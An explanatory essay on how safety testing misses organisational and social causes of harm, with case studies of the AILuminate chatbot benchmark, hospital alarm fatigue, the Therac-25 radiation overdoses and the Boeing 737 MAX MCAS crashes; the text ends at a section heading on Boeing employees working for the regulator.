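# Organisational and social causes of harm that technical safety testing misses

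## What technical safety testing examines and what it leaves out

Technical safety testing checks a system's own behaviour against set criteria, before or during its use. Engineers test brakes, aircraft software and radiation machines this way, and AI developers test chatbots similarly, using benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), simulations, trials and adversarial probing. Testing finds many faults, but machines that passed their tests have still injured people for reasons largely outside the machine, such as how the manufacturer handled complaints, how many people were on shift and which patients could afford care.

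A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that make it work. A heart monitor, for example, belongs to a system that includes the nurses who respond to it, the manager who sets the rota and the regulator who approved the device. Much of the argument about safety tests depends on whether someone has tested only the technology or the whole system.

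### The parts of a test

A safety test has four parts: a system, a set of conditions, a measure and a threshold for passing. In a crash test, the system is a car, the conditions are a barrier and a fixed speed, the measure is the force on a dummy, and the threshold is the largest force the rules allow.

Tests of AI have the same structure. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. The system tested is a general-purpose chatbot. The conditions are 12,000 written prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks for getting round a refusal. The measure is the percentage of answers that break a written policy. A panel of language models evaluates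 the answers, and people check a small sample of the results.

The thresholds convert that percentage into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires violations in at most 0.1% of answers, which is 12 answers out of 12,000. The other grades depend on a ratio:

S* = (violation rate of the chatbot) ÷ (violation rate of a reference system)

The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring small, openly available models. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". If the reference model breaks the policy in 2% of its answers, a chatbot that does so in 2.5%, or 300 answers, has a ratio of 1.25 and is graded "Good". This is a sensible way to compare products, provided the reader knows that "Good" means roughly level with the reference.

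Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their evaluation. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one reply, the prompts are in American English and follow US norms, and no expert attacker takes part. Raters of medical, legal or financial answers check for advice and a disclaimer but are told not to judge accuracy, so a false medical answer with a proper disclaimer passes. The paper states that no evaluation can guarantee safety. But the top-level grade is also meant to help non-technical people decide whether to release or buy a system, and a manager in a purchasing meeting will see the one-word grade but probably not the pages of limitations.

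Red-teaming, which came to AI from the military and from computer security, means probing a system as an adversary would, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, describe the usual procedure for generative AI: organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and use the results to correct the model and test later ones. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". In practice most of it consists of typing prompts. Singh and colleagues argue that red teams should also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, since red-teaming in other fields often exposes organisational gaps. (The people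 who do the probing have working conditions too.)

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two purposes of testing, which NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* calls verification and validation. Verification shows that a product meets its requirements, which are statements of what it "shall" do. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment, with typical users. In the handbook's words, verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" If a requirement states that a heart monitor shall sound an alarm within two seconds of a drop in heart rate, an engineer can verify this with a stopwatch. To validate the monitor, someone has to give it to nurses in a setting similar to a ward.

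Verification cannot reveal that a requirement is missing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but the legs also produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers could expect this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the processor load, and it registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

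Validation comes closer to real use, but someone still has to choose or build the conditions, and a simulation can change the behaviour it is supposed to reproduce. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in the certified aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose when an aircraft stops. Pilots therefore never felt the aircraft stop, and they pressed the brakes longer and harder than they needed to.

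Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, conclude that neither activity generally captures how a complex system behaves in real use. This slightly understates what validation covers as NASA defines it, which requires realistic conditions and ordinary users. A more defensible claim is that validation covers only the conditions somebody anticipated, with the staff and training available during the trial. If a third of the ward's posts are vacant two years later, nobody has tested the monitor under those conditions unless somebody has repeated the validation.

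### Safety as a property of the whole system

The lander was lost because of how its sensors, legs, software and engines interacted, although each worked as specified. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, calls such events system accidents, to distinguish them from accidents in which a component fails. She argues that traditional risk analysis handles both system accidents and organisational risk badly because it looks for chains of failures.

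The traditional method divides a system into components, estimates how likely each is to fail, and combines the estimates. This works when the components act independently and behave the same alone as they do together. For example, one can find an engine's weight by weighing its parts separately and adding the results. But safety depends on how the parts interact, so engineers call it an emergent property.

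Whether a device works safely depends as much on its surroundings as on its parts. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-hire company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device would have passed a test in a car park, but on a ferry the cars moved with their engines off, so it disabled them all. They could not drive off at the port, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

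Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a loss. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some circumstances, and a loss is the harm itself. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and how close the nearest town is, which the plant's engineers do not control. The AILuminate benchmark uses the OECD's looser definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm, and applies it to the content of a chatbot's answers. Ghosh and colleagues add that they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

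The word "system" also has different meanings. In the benchmark, it means a chatbot and any filters it has. Kroll and colleagues use it for the whole deployment, including procurement, review, incentives and working habits, so by their definition a benchmark score describes only a component. They consider good components necessary for safety but not sufficient. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective paper without measurements of its own, also treats AI safety as a property of the deployment rather than the model.

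Nobody can test everything, so a system defined this broadly needs a boundary. Leveson and Thomas say that the analyst chooses the boundary, and that the most useful one includes whatever the designers can partly control. This makes the task finite, but the boundary then depends on who draws it. The manufacturer of a heart monitor does not control a hospital's rota and will reasonably leave it out. The hospital, which does control the rota, may assume that the manufacturer has already done the testing.

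### An alarm on a ward

An invented example shows what this can cost. A hospital buys an alarm with a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it sounds in 95 of every 100 real emergencies. In one month the ward has 100 emergencies. The alarm sounds for 95 of them and also goes off 855 times for nothing, so the staff face 950 alerts. They have time to answer 570, or 60%. If they cannot tell a real alert from a false one until they reach the bed, they answer 60% of the real ones as well:

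0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

The ward catches 57 out of 100 emergencies. The alarm misses 5, so its 95% detection rate is still correct, and staff miss the other 38 because they don't have enough time.

| Change | Real alerts | False alerts | Alerts that staff can answer | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 855 | 570 of 950 (60%) | 57 |
| More sensitive alarm, more false alerts | 99 | 1,041 | 570 of 1,140 (50%) | about 50 |
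| More staff | 95 | 855 | 760 of 950 (80%) | 76 |
| Fewer false alerts | 95 | 475 | 570 of 570 (100%) | 95 |

The more sensitive alarm scores 99% on the laboratory test, up from 95%, but the ward catches fewer emergencies than before. An engineer who saw only the test result would call the new alarm an improvement.

The arithmetic assumes that staff answer alerts at random. Experienced nurses do better than chance because they know which patients are frail. But the calculation also holds the number of answered alerts constant, and staff tire. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and earlier studies found that over 80% of alarms needed no clinical action. Staff who hear so many alarms grow insensitive to them and respond late or not at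 all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

Hospitals can measure how staff respond to software separately from how accurate the software is. TREWS is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that over two years at five hospitals, TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases and produced 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, but for only 53% within an hour. Multiplying 82% by 53% would not give the share of sepsis cases that were both detected and evaluated within an hour, because staff may well have turned first to the patients who looked most ill. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the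 patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of a competing product's alerts in 2023.

The same arithmetic applies wherever a person has to check a machine's output. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that human review of AI decisions can be formally in place and still fail if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

### Organisational, labour and social conditions

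Organisational conditions are the ways an organisation divides work, reports problems, sets deadlines and decides who may stop a release. For example, if a night nurse finds an alarm far too sensitive but only a committee that meets four times a year can change the setting, someone might tape over the loudspeaker before the committee meets.

Labour conditions cover who does the work around a system and their staffing levels, pay, training, contracts and protection. In the interviews behind *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), a nurse recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure fell. Someone had silenced the alarm, so the staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was worse than they had hoped. The monitor could detect the drop, but staff on the ward had come to treat its alarms as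 background noise.

Social conditions are the ways a society distributes money, services, legal protection and trust among the people a system affects. If a home version of the alarm needs a steady internet connection, it will protect only the families who can pay for the connection, however well it performs in the laboratory.

These conditions overlap. For example, when a hospital board freezes hiring, its organisational decision becomes a labour condition for the nurses.

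### Three ways of missing a harm

A condition of this kind can escape a safety test in three ways, and the remedy depends on which of them occurred.

Sometimes nobody tested the condition that mattered. The hospital measured how often the alarm sounded but not how many alerts the staff answered. Nobody tested for the noise in the lander's legs, which no requirement mentioned, or for the hire cars on the ferry. Wider testing is the remedy, but it requires somebody to think of the missing condition beforehand.

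Sometimes people tested the condition under wrong assumptions. The hospital did count answered alerts, but during a trial with extra nurses on the ward. Leveson and Thomas cite an airliner's lithium-ion batteries, for which the manufacturer had calculated that one cell would vent every 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, so the assumptions behind the calculation probably did not hold in service. People can make the same mistake when they reuse a product, and NASA warns its engineers not to rely on a product's record in one system when they put it into another. The remedy in these cases is to write down the assumptions and compare them with actual use.

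Sometimes people noticed the danger but did not act on it. The nurses reported that they could not keep up, and the reports went into a file. Kroll and colleagues describe a case at Silicon Valley Bank, where the risk department's stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. Another test would have added little, because the bank already had the result. The outcome in such a case depends on who receives the warning and whether that person has the power, and a reason, to stop the work.

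Kroll and colleagues believe that this last pattern is common, and that closer study of famous disasters reveals well-known risks that nobody acted on. They may be right, but investigators who already know the outcome can nearly always find a memo that warned of it. A warning is better evidence if it was dated before the harm, was specific enough to act on, and reached somebody with the authority to act. Many accidents also combine the three patterns. A company may leave one condition out of its tests, make a wrong assumption about another, and then dismiss the first complaints because the tests had gone well.

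## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three of them died as a result. There is no evidence that, before the accidents, AECL tested how the machine behaved when a practised operator typed quickly. AECL's safety analysis left out software errors, and the company dismissed several reports of injured patients.

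The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). It draws on lawsuits, letters and internal memos of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No official body investigated the accidents as a whole, and Leveson and Turner could not obtain AECL's records on management and quality control. Their account is therefore more reliable about what the machine did and what people wrote to each other than about why AECL made its decisions.

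### A machine with fewer independent safeguards

A medical accelerator produces a narrow beam of electrons that is dangerous to living tissue. For shallow tumours, the Therac-25 used magnets to spread this beam to a safe concentration. For deeper ones, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so this mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

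AECL and a French company, CGR, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to older accelerators that hospitals had used without one. Both models kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from starting when something is out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and chose not to include all the earlier interlocks. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly doing this, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware. They do not document which reason applied at AECL.

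### The six overdoses

Hospitals installed eleven of the machines and used them from 1983, apparently without incident, until June 1985. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. Leveson and Turner report these estimates for the six patients, each of whom received the radiation in a small area:

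| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than at Yakima in 1987 | Recovered after surgery, with minor disability |
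| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Became paralysed and died five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

The doses are rough estimates, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts. The overdoses clearly killed both patients at Tyler and probably shortened the life of the second Yakima patient, whose family sued on that ground.

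The machine's display showed overdoses as underdoses. At Hamilton it showed "no dose", and at Tyler it showed 6 units where the operator had requested 202. The beam was too intense for the instruments to measure correctly, so they gave a low reading. An operator who trusted the display would conclude that the patient had received too little and try again.

### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She corrected it, as she had many times before. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the software did:

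1. The operator filled in the prescription and reached the bottom line of the screen. The program took this to mean that she had finished entering data.
2. One routine read the entry, prepared the beam for X-rays and started to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and pressed the return key several times to get back to the bottom line.
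4. The program checked for changes only at the start of the magnet setting. It missed her correction, and the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays.
5. Another routine, running at the same time, used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The screen showed the correct prescription and the message "beam ready". She pressed the key for "beam on", and the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with neither the target nor the filter in its path.

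Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which simultaneous processes finish. The reconstruction relies on AECL's description to the FDA, and Leveson and Turner admit that it leaves some questions open. But the role of timing is well established, because people later reproduced the fault. It occurred only if the operator completed the whole correction within the eight seconds, so anyone who typed at a careful tester's pace saw the machine behave normally.

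When the first operators complained that data entry took too long, AECL changed the software so that they could copy values by pressing the return key. This encouraged fast typing, but nothing in the available evidence suggests that the company tested the effects of fast data entry before patients were hurt. The quality assurance manager told a meeting of hospital users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and Leveson argues in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware* (1995), that AECL confused reliability with safety.

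Working conditions made the accident worse. After the first burst, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the side of the machine described only as a "dose input 2" error. The machine classed the error as a pause, which the operator could override by pressing "P", and she did. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He was getting up from the table to find help when the second burst hit him.

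Operators routinely pressed "P". One operator involved in an accident testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because they were so common, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Nurses become insensitive to false alarms in the same way. The operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

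### How a physicist and an operator reproduced the fault

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the accident and could not make it display Malfunction 54. They suggested that an electrical fault had shocked the patient, but an independent engineering firm found no such fault. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, found the calibration satisfactory, and the centre started using the machine again on 7 April.

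Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the same message appeared. The intercom now worked, and she heard him moaning. Hager took the machine out of service and began his own investigation with her. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and after many attempts they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to trigger it at will.

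Hager's first measurement of the dose was about 804 rads, but the beam had overwhelmed his instrument too. After adjusting it, he measured more than 4,000 rads. An AECL engineer called the next day and said he could not reproduce the fault. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

The company had the source code and a machine to experiment on, but it needed the operator's knowledge of how she did her job. Leveson and Turner point out that the discovery also depended on Hager's persistence. The hospital at Yakima also had capable physicists, but they had been unable to explain the burn they saw.

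### What the manufacturer's safety analysis counted

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, which works back from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several unlikely failures would cause the event, the analyst adds their probabilities to approximate the event's probability. If several failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

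AECL's fault tree included a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. Another, "Computer selects wrong mode", had a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number, and they do not state what period or number of treatments the figures refer to. If the second number meant the chance per treatment, the error would occur about once in 7,000 years at a clinic giving 100 treatments a day. The Tyler overdoses, which closely resemble this event, happened three weeks apart.

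The estimates were so low because they apparently covered only hardware failures. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It also assumed that computer errors come from faulty components or random disturbances such as alpha particles, and that software does not wear out. The last assumption is true, but a program can contain mistakes from the beginning.

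AECL reasoned similarly after the Hamilton accident. It suspected one of the small switches that told the computer where the turntable was, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet it also told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. A simplified sum shows why the claim did not follow:

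total risk ≈ risk from the switches + risk from the software

If the two risks were equal, making the switches 100,000 times safer would make the machine only about twice as safe, because it would remove nearly all of the risk from the switches and none of the other. If the software caused the Hamilton overdose, as Leveson and Turner think probable, the new switches may have achieved even less.

### Where the incident reports went

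In September 1985, the hospital in Yakima received a letter containing AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement. When a patient there developed striped burns that winter, the staff considered many explanations and X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed in an overdose because of the improvement AECL had described. They still wrote to the company in January 1986. AECL replied with two pages of reasons why its machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although it had known about the Hamilton injury for seven months. The staff recorded the cause as unknown.

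The earliest warning had come from Marietta, where the patient immediately told the technician that she had been burned. The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and engineers called back three days later to say it could not. AECL later told the FDA that it had known nothing of the injury until a lawsuit arrived in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". According to the Tyler physicist, Still said AECL had received official notice of the suit in November 1985. Leveson and Turner found no investigation at that time and no system at AECL for following up reports of suspected accidents.

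The FDA apparently did not hear about the Marietta accident until after the Tyler accidents. At the time, the law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, so a manufacturer that did not believe a hospital's report of an injury could keep it from reaching the FDA. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

AECL told the FDA and the Canadian radiation regulator about the Hamilton report. It also wrote to four US users asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended that the machine have a separate sensor, independent of the computer, to confirm the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for such a device in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January, but AECL did not install one. The regulator had also wanted certain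 dose malfunctions to end the treatment instead of pausing it, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

Hager, at Tyler, claimed that he asked AECL about other overexposures after the first accident there and that its staff said they knew of none. His hospital stood to benefit from this account, but AECL's written reply to Yakima a month earlier makes it easy to believe.

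The FDA first heard of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. On 15 April 1986, AECL filed its own report and wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and immobilise the switch, for example with electrical tape. The FDA complained that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and required the company to send another. Users then formed their own group and complained at its first meeting about incomplete information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours.

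Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25 as a case in which overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators led people to discount incidents. The letters support the general point, but this wording understates the manufacturer's responsibility. The operators had no means of detecting an overdose, and the Canadian regulator had asked for the right kind of safeguard before either Tyler patient was injured. Only AECL had received complaints from several of the hospitals, and it told some of them that there had been no other complaints.

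### Was it simply bad software?

Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) calls the case one of the best-known "killer software bugs", though it also mentions the missing interlocks. Philip Sarin's abstract of Leveson and Turner's article attributes the overdoses mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's poor software practices.

A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years with very little documentation, and an FDA reviewer remarked on the apparent lack of a test plan. Different routines changed the same memory without proper coordination. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from omissions in the requirements, so the Therac-25 is fairly unusual in that it involved outright coding errors.

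Better code review would have had a good chance of preventing three of the overdoses, the two at Tyler and the one at Yakima in 1987. The Yakima overdose came from a different error than those at Tyler. During set-up, the program checked the turntable only if a number stored in memory was not zero. Instead of setting that number to a fixed value, the program added one to it on every pass. The memory space could hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at such a moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the position meant only for aligning the patient. AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed value each time. A careful reader of the code could have questioned that line, as well as the way routines shared memory in the Tyler case.

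More testing would have been less certain to help. Leveson calls the software "untestable", meaning that standard techniques would probably have missed the known errors. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller of the FDA, who thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator's exact timing. Nobody established which error caused the other three overdoses, though Miller suspected that the Hamilton accident and the second Yakima accident had the same cause.

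Better reporting would have helped the second Tyler patient most. Hager put the machine back into service believing that his hospital's accident was the only one. If he had known about Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima, he would have had strong reason to leave it off. Reporting could not have helped the first patient injured, and it would have helped the others only if someone had investigated properly. The manufacturer and two governments knew about the Hamilton injury, but the repair that followed was to the wrong part.

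By January 1987, AECL had enough reports to act on, but the changes planned after the Tyler accidents were still not in place. One of its managers said these changes would have prevented the second Yakima accident. The independent turntable sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended 16 months earlier would probably have prevented it too. The sensor might not have saved the Tyler patients, because their turntable was where the screen indicated and the beam settings were wrong.

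The best evidence that software alone did not cause the accidents comes from the older Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. After hearing about Tyler, he tested the students' unusual ways of editing and found that they triggered the same software error. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. Because AECL left such protection out of the Therac-25, the same error killed two people at Tyler.

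After the second Yakima accident, the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25 and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. The final repairs also included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Miller wrote in 1987 that he would not be surprised if more software errors appeared, but was confident the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

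## The Boeing 737 MAX and its assumptions about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, entered passenger service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both times a sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

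Boeing had considered in its safety assessment that MCAS might push the nose down by mistake. It accepted the risk because it assumed pilots would recognise the fault and correct it almost at once. It tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off in a real cockpit.

Much of the evidence comes from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers. Its facts about the flights come from the preliminary accident reports. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is longer and angrier. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according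 to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it quotes many of Boeing's own emails and minutes, which readers can judge for themselves.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. During early design work, Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down:

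1. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted.
2. If a sensor reported an angle of attack above a set threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reported angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

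With a broken sensor, the reported angle might never fall, so the cycle could continue indefinitely. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after four cycles. To end the cycle, the pilots had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

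MCAS was originally weaker. According to the House committee, it activated only at higher speeds, when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load on an aircraft in a hard manoeuvre) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old one. The NTSB does not list G-force among the conditions for activating the version Boeing delivered. That version took its angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so one false reading was enough to activate it.

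The MAX's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing offered the tanker's record to regulators as sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Its pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the control stick. The tanker's record was therefore little guide to how the version on the MAX would behave.

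### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions about pilots were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It had also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models.

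"Immediate" is vague, but the House committee cites FAA guidance that assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing wrote in an internal document of July 2015 that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and that a "slow reaction time scenario", of more than ten seconds, was "catastrophic" because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The committee traces this finding to a simulator session in November 2012 and concludes that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The document does not make clear whether the pilot was slow or delayed on purpose to see what would happen, but in either case Boeing knew that a delay of this length could destroy the aircraft.

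A delay of a few seconds gives the pilot more to reverse. As a rough calculation, if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a constant rate over ten seconds, a pilot who reacts after four seconds has 1 degree to reverse, while one who reacts after ten has the full 2.5, in an aircraft that has been gaining speed. The 2012 session took place more than three years before the redesign, so it presumably tested the weaker version.

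A typical reaction time is also the wrong figure for a safety assessment. If 95 crews out of 100 react within four seconds and the other five take more than ten, the typical time is still about four seconds, but one crew in 20 may lose the aircraft.

Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and noted that no rule required the company to do so.

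Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, one that could increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. This is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements were for equipment, procedures and training. The assumption about pilots therefore affected the design, because a more severe rating would have required stronger protection against the fault.

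The two reports seem to disagree about what Boeing did after it made MCAS more powerful. The committee says that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system, while the NTSB says that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing kept the rating. Both can be largely right, because the pilots reassessed how bad the fault would be, but Boeing later told the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of the single and multiple failures that might cause it.

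### The missing alarms

In the simulator, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column grow heavier and watch the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall. The aircraft's computers use the same sensor to correct speed and altitude, so the crews also received alerts that the instruments on the two sides disagreed. The Ethiopian crew received a general caution as well. These alarms began around take-off, before MCAS activated, and several of them had their own checklists. The airline crews therefore had to work out which of several apparent problems was the urgent one,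 whereas a pilot in Boeing's simulator had only one problem to identify.

None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it each time with the switches on the control wheel, but did not fully reverse the last few movements. On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began a partial correction about three seconds after it ended, which was about 12 seconds after MCAS started.

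The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. This gap was foreseeable. A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a given design, and that existing ways of validating pilots' responses needed improvement.

Most Boeing airliners have a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 family does not, and the FAA exempted the MAX from the relevant rules after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. A simpler alert, meant to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet because of a software error. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.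 The alert might have helped the crews identify the fault, but it would also have added another alarm.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

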